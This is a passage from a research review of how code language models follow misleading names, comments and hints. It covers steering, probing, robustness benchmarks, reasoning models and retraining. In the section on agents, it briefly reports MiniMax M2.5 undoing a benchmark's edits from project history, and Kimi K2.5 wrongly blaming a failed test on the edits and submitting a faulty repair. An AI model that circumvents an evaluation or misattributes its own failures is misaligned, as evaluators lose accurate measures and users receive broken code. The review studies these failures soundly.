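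| Qwen2.5-14B, HumanEval-X | 94.6 | 85.3 | 93.5 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CruxEval-X | 92.1 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, HumanEval-X | 90.3 | 80.2 | 87.3 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, CruxEval-X | 91.6 | 81.1 | 86.2 | 49 |

These results show that changing where some heads attend changes the answers, which attention weights alone can't show. They don't show that the models originally failed because those heads were attending to the wrong place. The researchers report no results for steering on the original programs or towards randomly chosen tokens. Some of the recovery may therefore be a general improvement unrelated to obfuscation, as the 107% in the first row suggests. About 70% of the improvement in that row comes from the renamed programs, where accuracy rose from the unusual 40.2% to 78.3%.

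Steering also raised the share of correct answers with a substantial explanation from 71% to 76%, and lengthened those explanations from 135 to 144 tokens on average. Writing out the steps often helps with output prediction, so the added explanation could account for some of the gain. Telling the models in the prompt which tokens mattered worked less well than steering in seven of the eight comparisons, and it lowered DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy on HumanEval-X from 80.2% to 68.0%.

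The researchers also tested four other edits on a small set of 80 programs. Steering raised accuracy from 63.8% to 71.3% on programs with an added decoy branch, and from 67.5% to 74.6% on programs with a restructured loop. It made no difference when the edit negated a condition and swapped its branches, or replaced `a+b` with the equivalent `(a^b)+2*(a&b)`. In those two cases the difficulty lies inside a single expression, and directing more attention to it doesn't help a model that misjudges what the expression does.

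### Following one misleading word

Steering affects many tokens at once, so it can't show what a particular misleading word does inside a model. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of changing one or two small pieces of text. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python programs. In the first program of each set, the code agrees with a cue, such as a function name or comment. The second has the same code with a misleading cue, and the third has the same cue as the first but code that behaves differently.

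In the first program of one set, the cue contains the word "even" and the code tests for even numbers. For the second, the researchers changed "even" to "odd" in the cue, so the cue suggests False although the correct output is still True. For the third, they kept "even" in the cue and changed a `0` in the code to `1`. All the versions have the same number of tokens, so every unchanged token keeps its position.

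Four open models predicted the programs' outputs at temperature zero. The table gives the percentage they got right.

| Model | Cue and code agree | Cue changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9 | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8 | 35.6 | 33.3 |

When the cue conflicted with the code, accuracy fell by 39.7 percentage points on average, and up to 49% of answers matched the misleading cue. The programs in which only the cue changed give the clearest evidence, because the code is identical to the original and the changed cue must have caused any new answer. When the code changes instead, a model might repeat the old answer because it overlooked a single altered token, without relying on the cue.

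These rates don't measure how often misleading cues cause errors in ordinary code. The researchers kept a pair of programs only if at least one of the four models answered the agreeing version correctly and then followed the cue in the conflicting version. This rule guarantees that at least a quarter of all answers go from right to wrong, which accounts for 25 of the 39.7 points before subtracting any answers that went from wrong to right.

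Abdelsalam and colleagues used activation patching to trace the effect inside the models. They ran a model on both versions of a program and saved the residual stream at every layer and token. They ran one version again, replacing the state at one token and layer with the saved state from the other version. If the model's preference moves towards the other version's answer, the saved state contains information that affects the answer.

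They measured the movement with a recovery score, which in its usual form is

recovery = (m_patched − m_destination) / (m_source − m_destination).

Here m is the model's preference for one answer over the other, measured as the difference between their raw scores. The source run supplies the copied state, and the destination run receives it. Suppose a model prefers True by 2 points when the cue contains "even" and False by 1 point when it contains "odd". If copying one state from the "even" run into the "odd" run makes the model prefer True by 0.5 points, recovery is (0.5 + 1) / (2 + 1), or 0.5, which means the copied state has restored half of the difference.

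In the even/odd example, the researchers copied states from Qwen2.5 7B's "odd" run into its "even" run. Recovery was high in the early layers at the changed word, in later layers at the parity test's `0`, and in the final layers at the prompt's last token. The sequence was similar in other programs. The effect was typically strongest near layer 2 at the changed text, near layers 10 to 11 at a few intermediate tokens, and near layers 23 to 26 at the last token. Qwen2.5 has 28 layers and the other models have 32.

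Median recovery was about 1 at both the beginning and end of this sequence, as we would expect. Copying the state of a changed word after two layers is almost the same as changing the word itself, and copying the last token's state just before the output almost copies the answer. The intermediate tokens are more informative. The median run had only one with a recovery of at least 0.3, the minimum the researchers required, though some runs had many more.

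The `0` token is the same in both versions, so its state can differ only because attention has brought in information from the changed cue. The misleading word had therefore altered the model's representation of the code before the model began to answer, rather than only competing with an independent reading of the code at the end.

Patching shows that a state is enough to change the answer, but not whether the model needs that state or which heads supplied the information. The sequence was similar whether the researchers changed the cue or the code, so it doesn't explain why the model so often follows the cue over the code.

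Abdelsalam and colleagues found a related effect when the models wrote unit tests, which check a function's result for chosen inputs. For conflicting programs, the share of checks that passed fell by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points, and many of the failing checks expected the result that the cue suggested. As in fault localization, whether this is a mistake depends on the intended behaviour, and the programs had no independent specification. Up to 15% of the checks used inputs for which the code and the cue imply the same result, so they pass without revealing the conflict, which is worse for a programmer than a failure.

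### What probes find about behaviour

Models can follow misleading cues and still have information about what the code does. For example, the variable-role probes that Vasson and colleagues trained depended little on the variable's own name, but they still classified the role as present in about 70% of the programs in which an edit had removed it.

For example, a variable called `total` accumulates a sum through the line `total += result`. Renaming it `idx` does not affect that role, but changing the line to `total = result` removes it, because the variable then holds only the latest value. The probes ranked the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of such pairs. A simple classifier that used only character sequences from the code reached 75%, so much of the probes' success was possible without any model of the code's behaviour.

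A probe can rank a pair correctly and still accept both programs. If it scores the original at 0.9 and the edited version at 0.7, both pass a threshold of 0.5. The probes responded to the loss of the role, but they responded even more to the surrounding code, which the edit left almost unchanged. Some errors may also come from the labels. An automated tool assigned the roles, and it found only 68% of those that a person identified when checking 660 selected variables. Language models, rather than tests, confirmed that the edits removed the roles.

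Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used a language with no misleading names. Its five commands move a robot forward on a grid, turn it left or right, and make it put down or pick up a marker. Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter model on 500,000 random programs. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the grids the program produced from them, but never the states in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

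The researchers probed the model's states as it wrote each command to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. A linear probe scored 63.2% and a more powerful one 82.3%. During the second half of training, these scores rose closely in step with the model's ability to write correct programs.

The model's states might have contained only a list of the commands, and the probe might have learned to execute them. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings and trained new probes on the same states. If the states held only a list, the new probes should have done as well as the original.

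| Meaning of the commands | Linear probe (%) | More powerful probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2 | 82.3 |
| Left and right turns exchanged | 57.3 | 80.6 |
| All five commands reassigned | 53.1 | 76.1 |

The researchers conclude that the model represents the commands' original meanings. The best evidence is the linear probe's drop of 5.9 points after they swapped the turns. The larger drop after they reassigned all five commands is harder to interpret. Originally, two commands only handled markers and didn't affect anything the probes had to predict. Under the new meanings, every command turns or moves the robot, so its state is harder to follow even from a perfect list of the commands.

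The prompt may also favour the original meanings because it contains the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original rules but not under the altered ones. A probe could use this information to predict the robot's state near the end of a program even if the model had not followed each step. Comparing the probe's accuracy on early and late commands would help test this.

Other studies suggest that models don't represent each programming language separately. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) converted a model's intermediate states directly into predictions of the next token. In the later half of the layers, these predictions included English words and programming keywords before the expected output became more likely. The researchers found neurons specific to most programming languages in Llama 3.1, but none for Java or C#,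 which closely resemble other languages.

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports that some neurons are specific to particular programming languages, that others matter for writing code in general, and that the middle layers contain concepts shared between languages. Vasson and colleagues also cite North and colleagues (2025), who found that the same attention heads carried information about variable types in three languages.

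Components shared across programming languages make it less likely that models rely only on the syntax of one language. But they don't show that models represent behaviour independently of names, because programmers use names such as `count` and `total` in every language. A component that responds to the word `count` would also be shared across languages.

### When the information doesn't decide the answer

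A model can have the information it needs and still give the wrong answer. One sign is that probes often do better than the models themselves. When Vasson and colleagues asked models directly whether a variable had a given role, the best, Gemma 3 27B, reached an average precision of 77% when given eight examples. Probes on smaller models reached about 90% on similar pairs. The probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples, so some of the gap may arise because they match the researchers' definitions of the roles more closely.

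Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, tested separately whether a model's internal state contains an answer and whether the model can use it. They gave models short Python programs whose output was a single digit and trained a probe at every layer to read the correct digit from the last token's state. They then copied that state into a second prompt, which contained the question but not the program, and ran the remaining layers. If these layers produced the correct digit, the state already held the answer in a form they could use.

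In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the answer became usable an average of 10.7 layers after the probe first found it, or 38% of the model's depth. Across 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth. The gap can't be negative, because an answer counts as usable only if the probe is also right at that layer. A few lucky early guesses by the probes could also lengthen the gap, although Chen and colleagues report that their main findings held when they required two or three correct layers in a row. The second prompt is also a demanding test, because a model can normally consult the code in its later layers.

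The researchers also compared programs that used a loop with programs that wrote out the same steps one after another. The probes first detected the answer at similar depths in the model for both versions, but the model's processing of the two diverged before it could use the answer. The difference was therefore more in how the model turned the answer into an output than in whether the answer was present.

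The strongest evidence that a surface feature can keep a model from using information it already has comes from Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*. They asked StarCoderBase, a model trained on code, to fill in a type annotation, which specifies whether a value is text, a number or something else. They started with annotations the model predicted correctly, then renamed variables or types, or removed other annotations, until it made a mistake.

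At each layer, they then took the average difference between the model's final-token states before and after the edits:

steering vector = average of (state before edits − state after edits).

They added these vectors to the model's states on other edited programs, all of which it had got wrong. The table gives the percentage of Python annotations this corrected in the 1-billion-parameter version.

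| Edit | Steering vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | 90 | 10 |
| Other annotations removed | 48 | 20 |
| Variables renamed | 24 | 17 |

Steering repaired 90% of the errors caused by renaming types in Python programs. It used the same vectors for every program, so the vectors couldn't supply the right type for a particular one. The model must already have had the information it needed to choose the right type, or still have been able to get it from the code. Vectors computed from TypeScript programs repaired 85% of the same errors, so the effect isn't specific to one language.

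Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model has a sound mechanism for predicting types and that the edits keep it from recognizing the task. The vectors may instead just make the model less likely to predict the artificial names the edits introduced, such as `Type0`. That would explain why the vectors work in both languages. Even then, the correct type would have to be the model's next choice, so the model would still have had useful information.

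Steering was only 7 points better than a random vector when the researchers had renamed variables. In one program, changing `config` to `__tmp0` made the model predict `Repository` instead of the dictionary type `dict`. A name like `config` is evidence about a variable's type, especially when the code barely uses the variable. Renaming may have removed information the model needed rather than kept it from using information it already had.

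Intervening on attention or internal states can change a model's answers, and probes can detect information about a program's behaviour that survives renaming. It is therefore likely that models sometimes represent what code does but still follow a misleading cue. However, none of these experiments shows a model doing both on the same program. A model that correctly answers True for the "even" version may have relied on the word rather than the parity test. Researchers could train a probe to read the true output from programs with neutral names, then apply it to the "odd" version when the model wrongly answers False. If the probe still found True, the cue would have overridden an answer the model had already computed.

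## Whether newer models, longer reasoning or retraining reduce the reliance

The strongest models' weights aren't public, so the evidence about them comes from their answers to edited programs. Those answers depend heavily on whether the model is allowed to reason before it replies, and some reported failures of new models may come from how researchers ran the test.

### A worst-case measure

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) was the first robustness benchmark for models that write code. It has more than 30 edits, each of which changes a function's description (through typing errors, synonyms, or translation into German and back), its name (`find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong`), the syntax of a half-written solution, or the format, such as tabs and blank lines. The model completes the function, and tests check the result. Human annotators judged that over 90% of the edited prompts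 kept their meaning.

ReCode measures worst-case performance. It randomly generates several versions of each problem for each type of edit, and counts the problem as solved only if the model succeeds on all of them. If a model solves all three versions of one problem but only two of the three versions of another, its average accuracy is 5/6, or 83%, but its worst-case score is 50%.

This suits a programmer who can't know which version of a prompt will fail. But the score falls as the number of versions grows, even if the edits do no harm. A model that samples its answers and succeeds with probability 0.9 each time has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. A fair comparison would also require five successes on the unedited prompt.

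ReCode found that 2022 models such as CodeGen and InCoder were most sensitive to its syntax edits. These models are far weaker than current ones, so ReCode is now useful mainly for its method.

### Newer models on edited programs

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested 14 models on output prediction, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They made two kinds of edit to the short Python functions in CruxEval. One changed the structure by swapping operands or branches, converting loops or adding dead code. The other replaced the names with common ones from real projects, which were unlikely to fit the function. They also tried new inputs for the unedited functions, and a second prompt that told the model to track types and consider exceptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

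| Model | Unedited | Structure changed | Names changed | Unedited, new inputs | Unedited, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.9 | 96.6 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

(The last two columns cover only the 684 functions for which the researchers had ten new inputs.)

The researchers conclude that GPT-5.2 is more sensitive to surface changes than Gemini 3 Pro. But GPT-5.2 scored just as badly on unedited code with the second prompt as it did on edited code with the first. Its 99.2% on unedited code with the first prompt is the unusual result, since it scored between 75% and 80% in every other condition. When the second prompt was used on unedited code, the model wrongly predicted an exception in about 4% of the cases it had got right with the first, which explains only a small part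 of the fall.

GPT-5.2 might have memorized the published answers, since CruxEval is public, and that might explain this. But with the second prompt, it scored 76% on both the original inputs and new ones. If it had memorized the answers, it should have done better on the original inputs, unless a few added instructions were enough to stop it from recalling them. Variation between runs might also explain the result, since Spiess and colleagues used the default settings of each company's service and warn that such services may change over time.

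On new inputs, GPT-5.2 evidently had trouble with particular functions, whatever the input. It predicted every output correctly for 56% of the functions. With an accuracy of 79.6%, it would have done so for only about 10% if its errors had been independent across ten inputs.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's results, described earlier, rank the same two families in the opposite order, since renaming a variable hurt Gemini 3 badly but not GPT-5.2. The programs and names differed, but that seems unlikely to explain such a complete reversal. Both large drops are more likely to come from something about the test runs than from a general weakness of either model. The eleven open models that Spiess and colleagues tested changed much less. In 19 of 22 comparisons, they lost fewer than 5 points or did better after the edit.

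A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, was stable on a different task. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested whether it could tell if a refactoring, which is meant to reorganize code without changing its behaviour, had preserved that behaviour. The model was right in 93.8% of cases on the first attempt, and its performance hardly changed when the researchers applied semantics-preserving edits. The task also requires the model to detect relevant changes, because some of the refactorings do alter behaviour. The researchers caution that the result applies only to the edits they tried and doesn't rule out memorization.

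Haroon and colleagues report that fault localization improved by 1.8% across successive Gemini versions and by an average of 1.0% across successive Claude versions, and they call for more fundamental advances in how models represent code. These averages are weak evidence of a trend, because large changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy on swapped arithmetic operators in Java fell from 69% to 32%, while accuracy on misplaced returns rose from 11% to 42%. The Gemini comparison also mixes a Pro model with models from the smaller Flash line. The task requires line numbers, so a model that understood code better but still miscounted lines would show little progress.

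The latest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models had appeared by December 2026, but the comparisons don't show how those models respond to edited code.

### Whether a model remembers the benchmark

High scores on old public benchmarks become harder to interpret with each generation, since newer models are more likely to have seen the answers in training. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tried to measure how much this helps. They define memorization advantage as

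advantage = |p(y|x) − p(y|x′)|,

where p(y|x) is the probability that a model gives output y for a training example x, and x′ is a similar example it has not seen.

Developers rarely publish their training data, so the researchers measured something else in practice. They changed each prompt in increasingly strong steps, scored three answers at each step, and took the largest drop between neighbouring steps:

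sensitivity = maxⱼ (mⱼ − mⱼ₊₁),

where mⱼ is the average score at step j. The idea is that a remembered answer is lost suddenly, while real understanding fades gradually. Scores of 0.90, 0.86, 0.31 and 0.30 give a sensitivity of 0.55. Scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30 give only 0.20, although the total loss is the same.

Djiré and colleagues tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks. StarCoder's sensitivity reached 0.8 on one set of programming problems, while Qwen2.5-Coder's mostly stayed below 0.4. Sensitivity was surprisingly low on Defects4J, the collection of real bugs that Haroon and colleagues had avoided, at 0.2 to 0.4 compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other program-repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues suggest that models may be generalizing from this data rather than merely memorizing it.

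That conclusion needs more support. A model that scores 0.2 on the original prompt can't lose more than 0.2, so low sensitivity may mean that the task was too hard. A model that has thoroughly memorized a famous bug might also recognize it after small changes. High sensitivity is ambiguous too, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model may fail on changed prompts for lack of relevant knowledge. Le and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing a program's input so that the remembered output became wrong.

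### Reasoning before answering

The clearest improvement comes from letting a model work through the code. Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *CodeCrash* on 1,279 output-prediction tasks from CruxEval and LiveCodeBench, with and without written step-by-step reasoning. They replaced all names with neutral placeholders, rewrote conditions in roundabout ways and inserted useless code, making these changes first separately and then together.

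They also added three kinds of false text. Misleading descriptions are general comments that plainly contradict the code, and misleading messages put similar text into print statements. These messages change what a program prints, but not the return value the model has to predict. False hints are more specific and sound plausible. For `count_even`, a misleading description might be that the loop never runs, while a false hint might be that the result for [3, 4, 6, 8] is 4.

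The table gives the average share of a model's original accuracy that each change removed.

| Change | Direct answer (%) | Step-by-step answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All structural edits together | 24.6 | 14.6 |
| Misleading descriptions | 24.1 | 14.9 |
| Misleading printed messages | 23.6 | 19.6 |
| False hints | 19.7 | 6.2 |

Writing out the steps reduced every loss, especially the loss from false hints. It also raised accuracy on unedited code, from 69% to 92% for GPT-4o. These results are consistent with a model filling gaps in its computation with cues from the text when it has to answer immediately. The benefit was small for some weaker models. Qwen2.5-14B's average loss, weighted over the four changes, fell only from 30.4% to 27.3%, while GPT-4o's fell from 18.1% to 4.2%. Some of the remaining losses may not come from misreading the code, because the researchers discarded step-by-step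 answers longer than 2,000 tokens, and edited programs can take longer to trace.

An instruction to ignore comments helped models only when they could reason before answering. On LiveCodeBench programs with misleading comments, the instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 70% to 82% when the model wrote out its steps, but only from 40% to 42% when it answered directly. The 82% was still well below the 92% it reached without the misleading comments.

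Lam and colleagues then tested reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering. The table shows the results on LiveCodeBench, with losses in percentage points.

| Model | Unedited (%) | Loss, structural edits | Loss, descriptions | Loss, false hints | Average reasoning tokens, unedited → hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0 | 0.6 | 12.3 | 19.6 | 240 → 330 |
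| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 28.4 | 1,084 → 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 906 → 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1,518 → 3,713 |

Structural edits hardly affected these models, but false text still affected some of them. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini against vague descriptions but made it more vulnerable to hints. Part of its 28-point loss with hints may come from answers that reached the 20,000-token limit. The average answer was 3,767 tokens long, so if the other answers were no shorter than usual, at most about 14% reached the limit, which would explain at most half of the loss. The model may also have treated the hint as information from the user rather than misread the code. Long reasoning doesn't make models vulnerable to hints in general, since DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B mostly resisted the same ones.

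In four of the 479 tasks, a false hint led QwQ-32B to produce more than 32,000 tokens of reasoning. According to Lam and colleagues, the model first worked out the correct output, then traced the program again because the hint didn't match. It kept expressing doubt about its answer, began trying out other possibilities, and finally wrote "Hmm" more than 12,000 times. Such cases are rare, but they could account for four of the model's net loss of five correct answers. They also bear on the question that the internal measurements left open, because a misleading comment overrode an answer that the model had already computed, at least in its written reasoning.

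The reasoning models at least wrote more when a false hint conflicted with the code. In the earlier comparison with students, models wrote no more with misleading names than with uninformative ones. A false hint directly contradicts the result, so a model that traces the code is bound to detect it, while a misleading name may never conflict with any step.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TREAT*, applied the CodeCrash changes to newer models. GPT-5 lost no accuracy on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.0% of its accuracy, so the paper's claim that all models degraded substantially doesn't match its own results. Other reasoning models did worse. Misleading comments reduced accuracy by 13.6% for o4-mini and 27.6% for Qwen3-235B, but by only 4.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. A model's being recent or large therefore doesn't guarantee that it is robust.

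Most models that answered directly lost over 20%. The best comparison is between DeepSeek-V3, which lost 28.3%, and DeepSeek-R1, which lost 2.8%, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. Most of that difference must come from R1's training to reason and its chance to reason before answering. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nearly all the unedited programs, so harder programs might reveal weaknesses that these did not.

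Surface changes do seem to cause some failures on harder tasks. *Capture the Flags* (2026) tested agents on security challenges after rewriting the programs without changing their behaviour. Combining several rewrites lowered performance substantially. Setting reasoning to high usually made little difference. It helped the GPT model somewhat, barely affected Kimi and slightly hurt Qwen.

### When a model can run the program

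An agent can learn what code does by running it as well as by reading it. Mahmud and colleagues, whose definition and 14 edits appeared earlier, tested whether this makes agents robust. They chose 54 issues from SWE-bench Verified and the newer SWE-bench Pro, and combined four models with two scaffolds, the programs through which a model searches files, edits them and runs commands, for a total of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Because they also ran each agent 20 times on the unedited code, their results avoid the selection problem that inflated the losses in fault localization.

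The edits lowered success in 13 of the 16 combinations, and in 6 of them the 95% interval excluded zero. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. The average loss was only about 2.2 percentage points, from original success rates between 76% and 89%. The largest was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with the simpler scaffold on SWE-bench Pro. Three issues caused about two thirds of that loss, so success on each fell by nearly 40 points.

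No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with one scaffold and 5.5 with the other. Because so few issues drive the averages, a different selection of issues could also change the ranking. Successful runs on SWE-bench Verified also took between 4.0% and 22.9% more effort after the edits, depending on the combination of model and scaffold.

Some of the harm came from searching the code rather than reading it. Two of the edits add decoys, which are pieces of dead code containing a word from the issue report. Claude Opus 4.5 searched one project for such a word, and the decoys among the results misled it. Text search is itself a surface method, since it finds names and strings whether or not they affect the program. An agent that relies on it can be misled even if its model reads each function perfectly.

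Running tests doesn't help if the agent misinterprets the result. In one case, a test failed after Kimi K2.5 changed the code, and the agent blamed a text string that the edit had split in two. It concluded that its own repair wasn't at fault and submitted it, though the repair was incorrect. Agents also sometimes removed the edits. MiniMax M2.5 found them in the project's history and restored the original code before starting the repair. When this happens, the measured loss understates how much the edits would have disturbed the agent.

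The evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now succeed about half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. These results don't show how a model reads code. An agent can misread a function because of its name and correct itself after a test fails, but the final result records only the success. The projects in such tasks also mostly have accurate names and comments, so a model that relies on them is seldom penalized.

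### Retraining on noisy requests

The attention steering in *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* leaves a model's weights unchanged, and CausalVul's adjustment applied only to small detectors. Developers could instead retrain a general code model on altered examples. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, using models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, including StarCoder and CodeLlama. They added typos, synonyms and rephrasings to the requests in a set of about 30,000 programming exercises, then fine-tuned each model on 32 altered versions of this data and, for comparison, on the original.

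Relative degradation measures robustness as the share of accuracy that a model loses when the request is noisy. Training on noisy requests usually lowered relative degradation by about 4% to 6%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean requests by about 1% to 3% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the numbers, because

accuracy on noisy requests = accuracy on clean requests × (1 − relative degradation).

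Training on noise can improve a model's robustness score and still leave it solving fewer requests, both clean and noisy. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning gives 40% accuracy on clean requests and a relative degradation of 15%, so the model solves 34% of the noisy ones. If training on noise lowers the degradation to 10% and clean accuracy to 39%, the model solves 35.1% of the noisy requests, slightly more than before. If clean accuracy instead falls to 37%, it solves only 33.3%.

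The noise in this study is in the request, not in a program the model has to read. A model that learns to understand "Wrihe a function" hasn't necessarily learned to ignore a false comment or a misleading variable name. The closest evidence on whether training can teach that comes from the vulnerability detectors, where training on one edit repaired the damage from that edit but not from others.

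Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, also deal with noisy requests, but their method needs no clean versions or correct solutions. The model first tries to clean up the request, then writes 64 programs for it. The method replaces all names in the programs with placeholders, groups the programs by syntax tree, and takes one from the largest group as the target. It then trains the model to produce similar programs from the noisy request. The researchers report consistent gains for several models.

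The grouping step correctly ignores names, but the similarity reward doesn't, because it compares the text of two programs after removing comments and extra spacing. If the target were `count_even` and a model wrote the same function with `total` in place of `count`, the reward would fall. It would fall less if the model kept every name but wrote `!=` for `==`, although the function would then count odd numbers. This training could therefore increase a model's reliance on surface features while making the model more tolerant of typing errors. A reward based on running tests would avoid the problem, but Yang and colleagues designed their method for cases where no tests are available.
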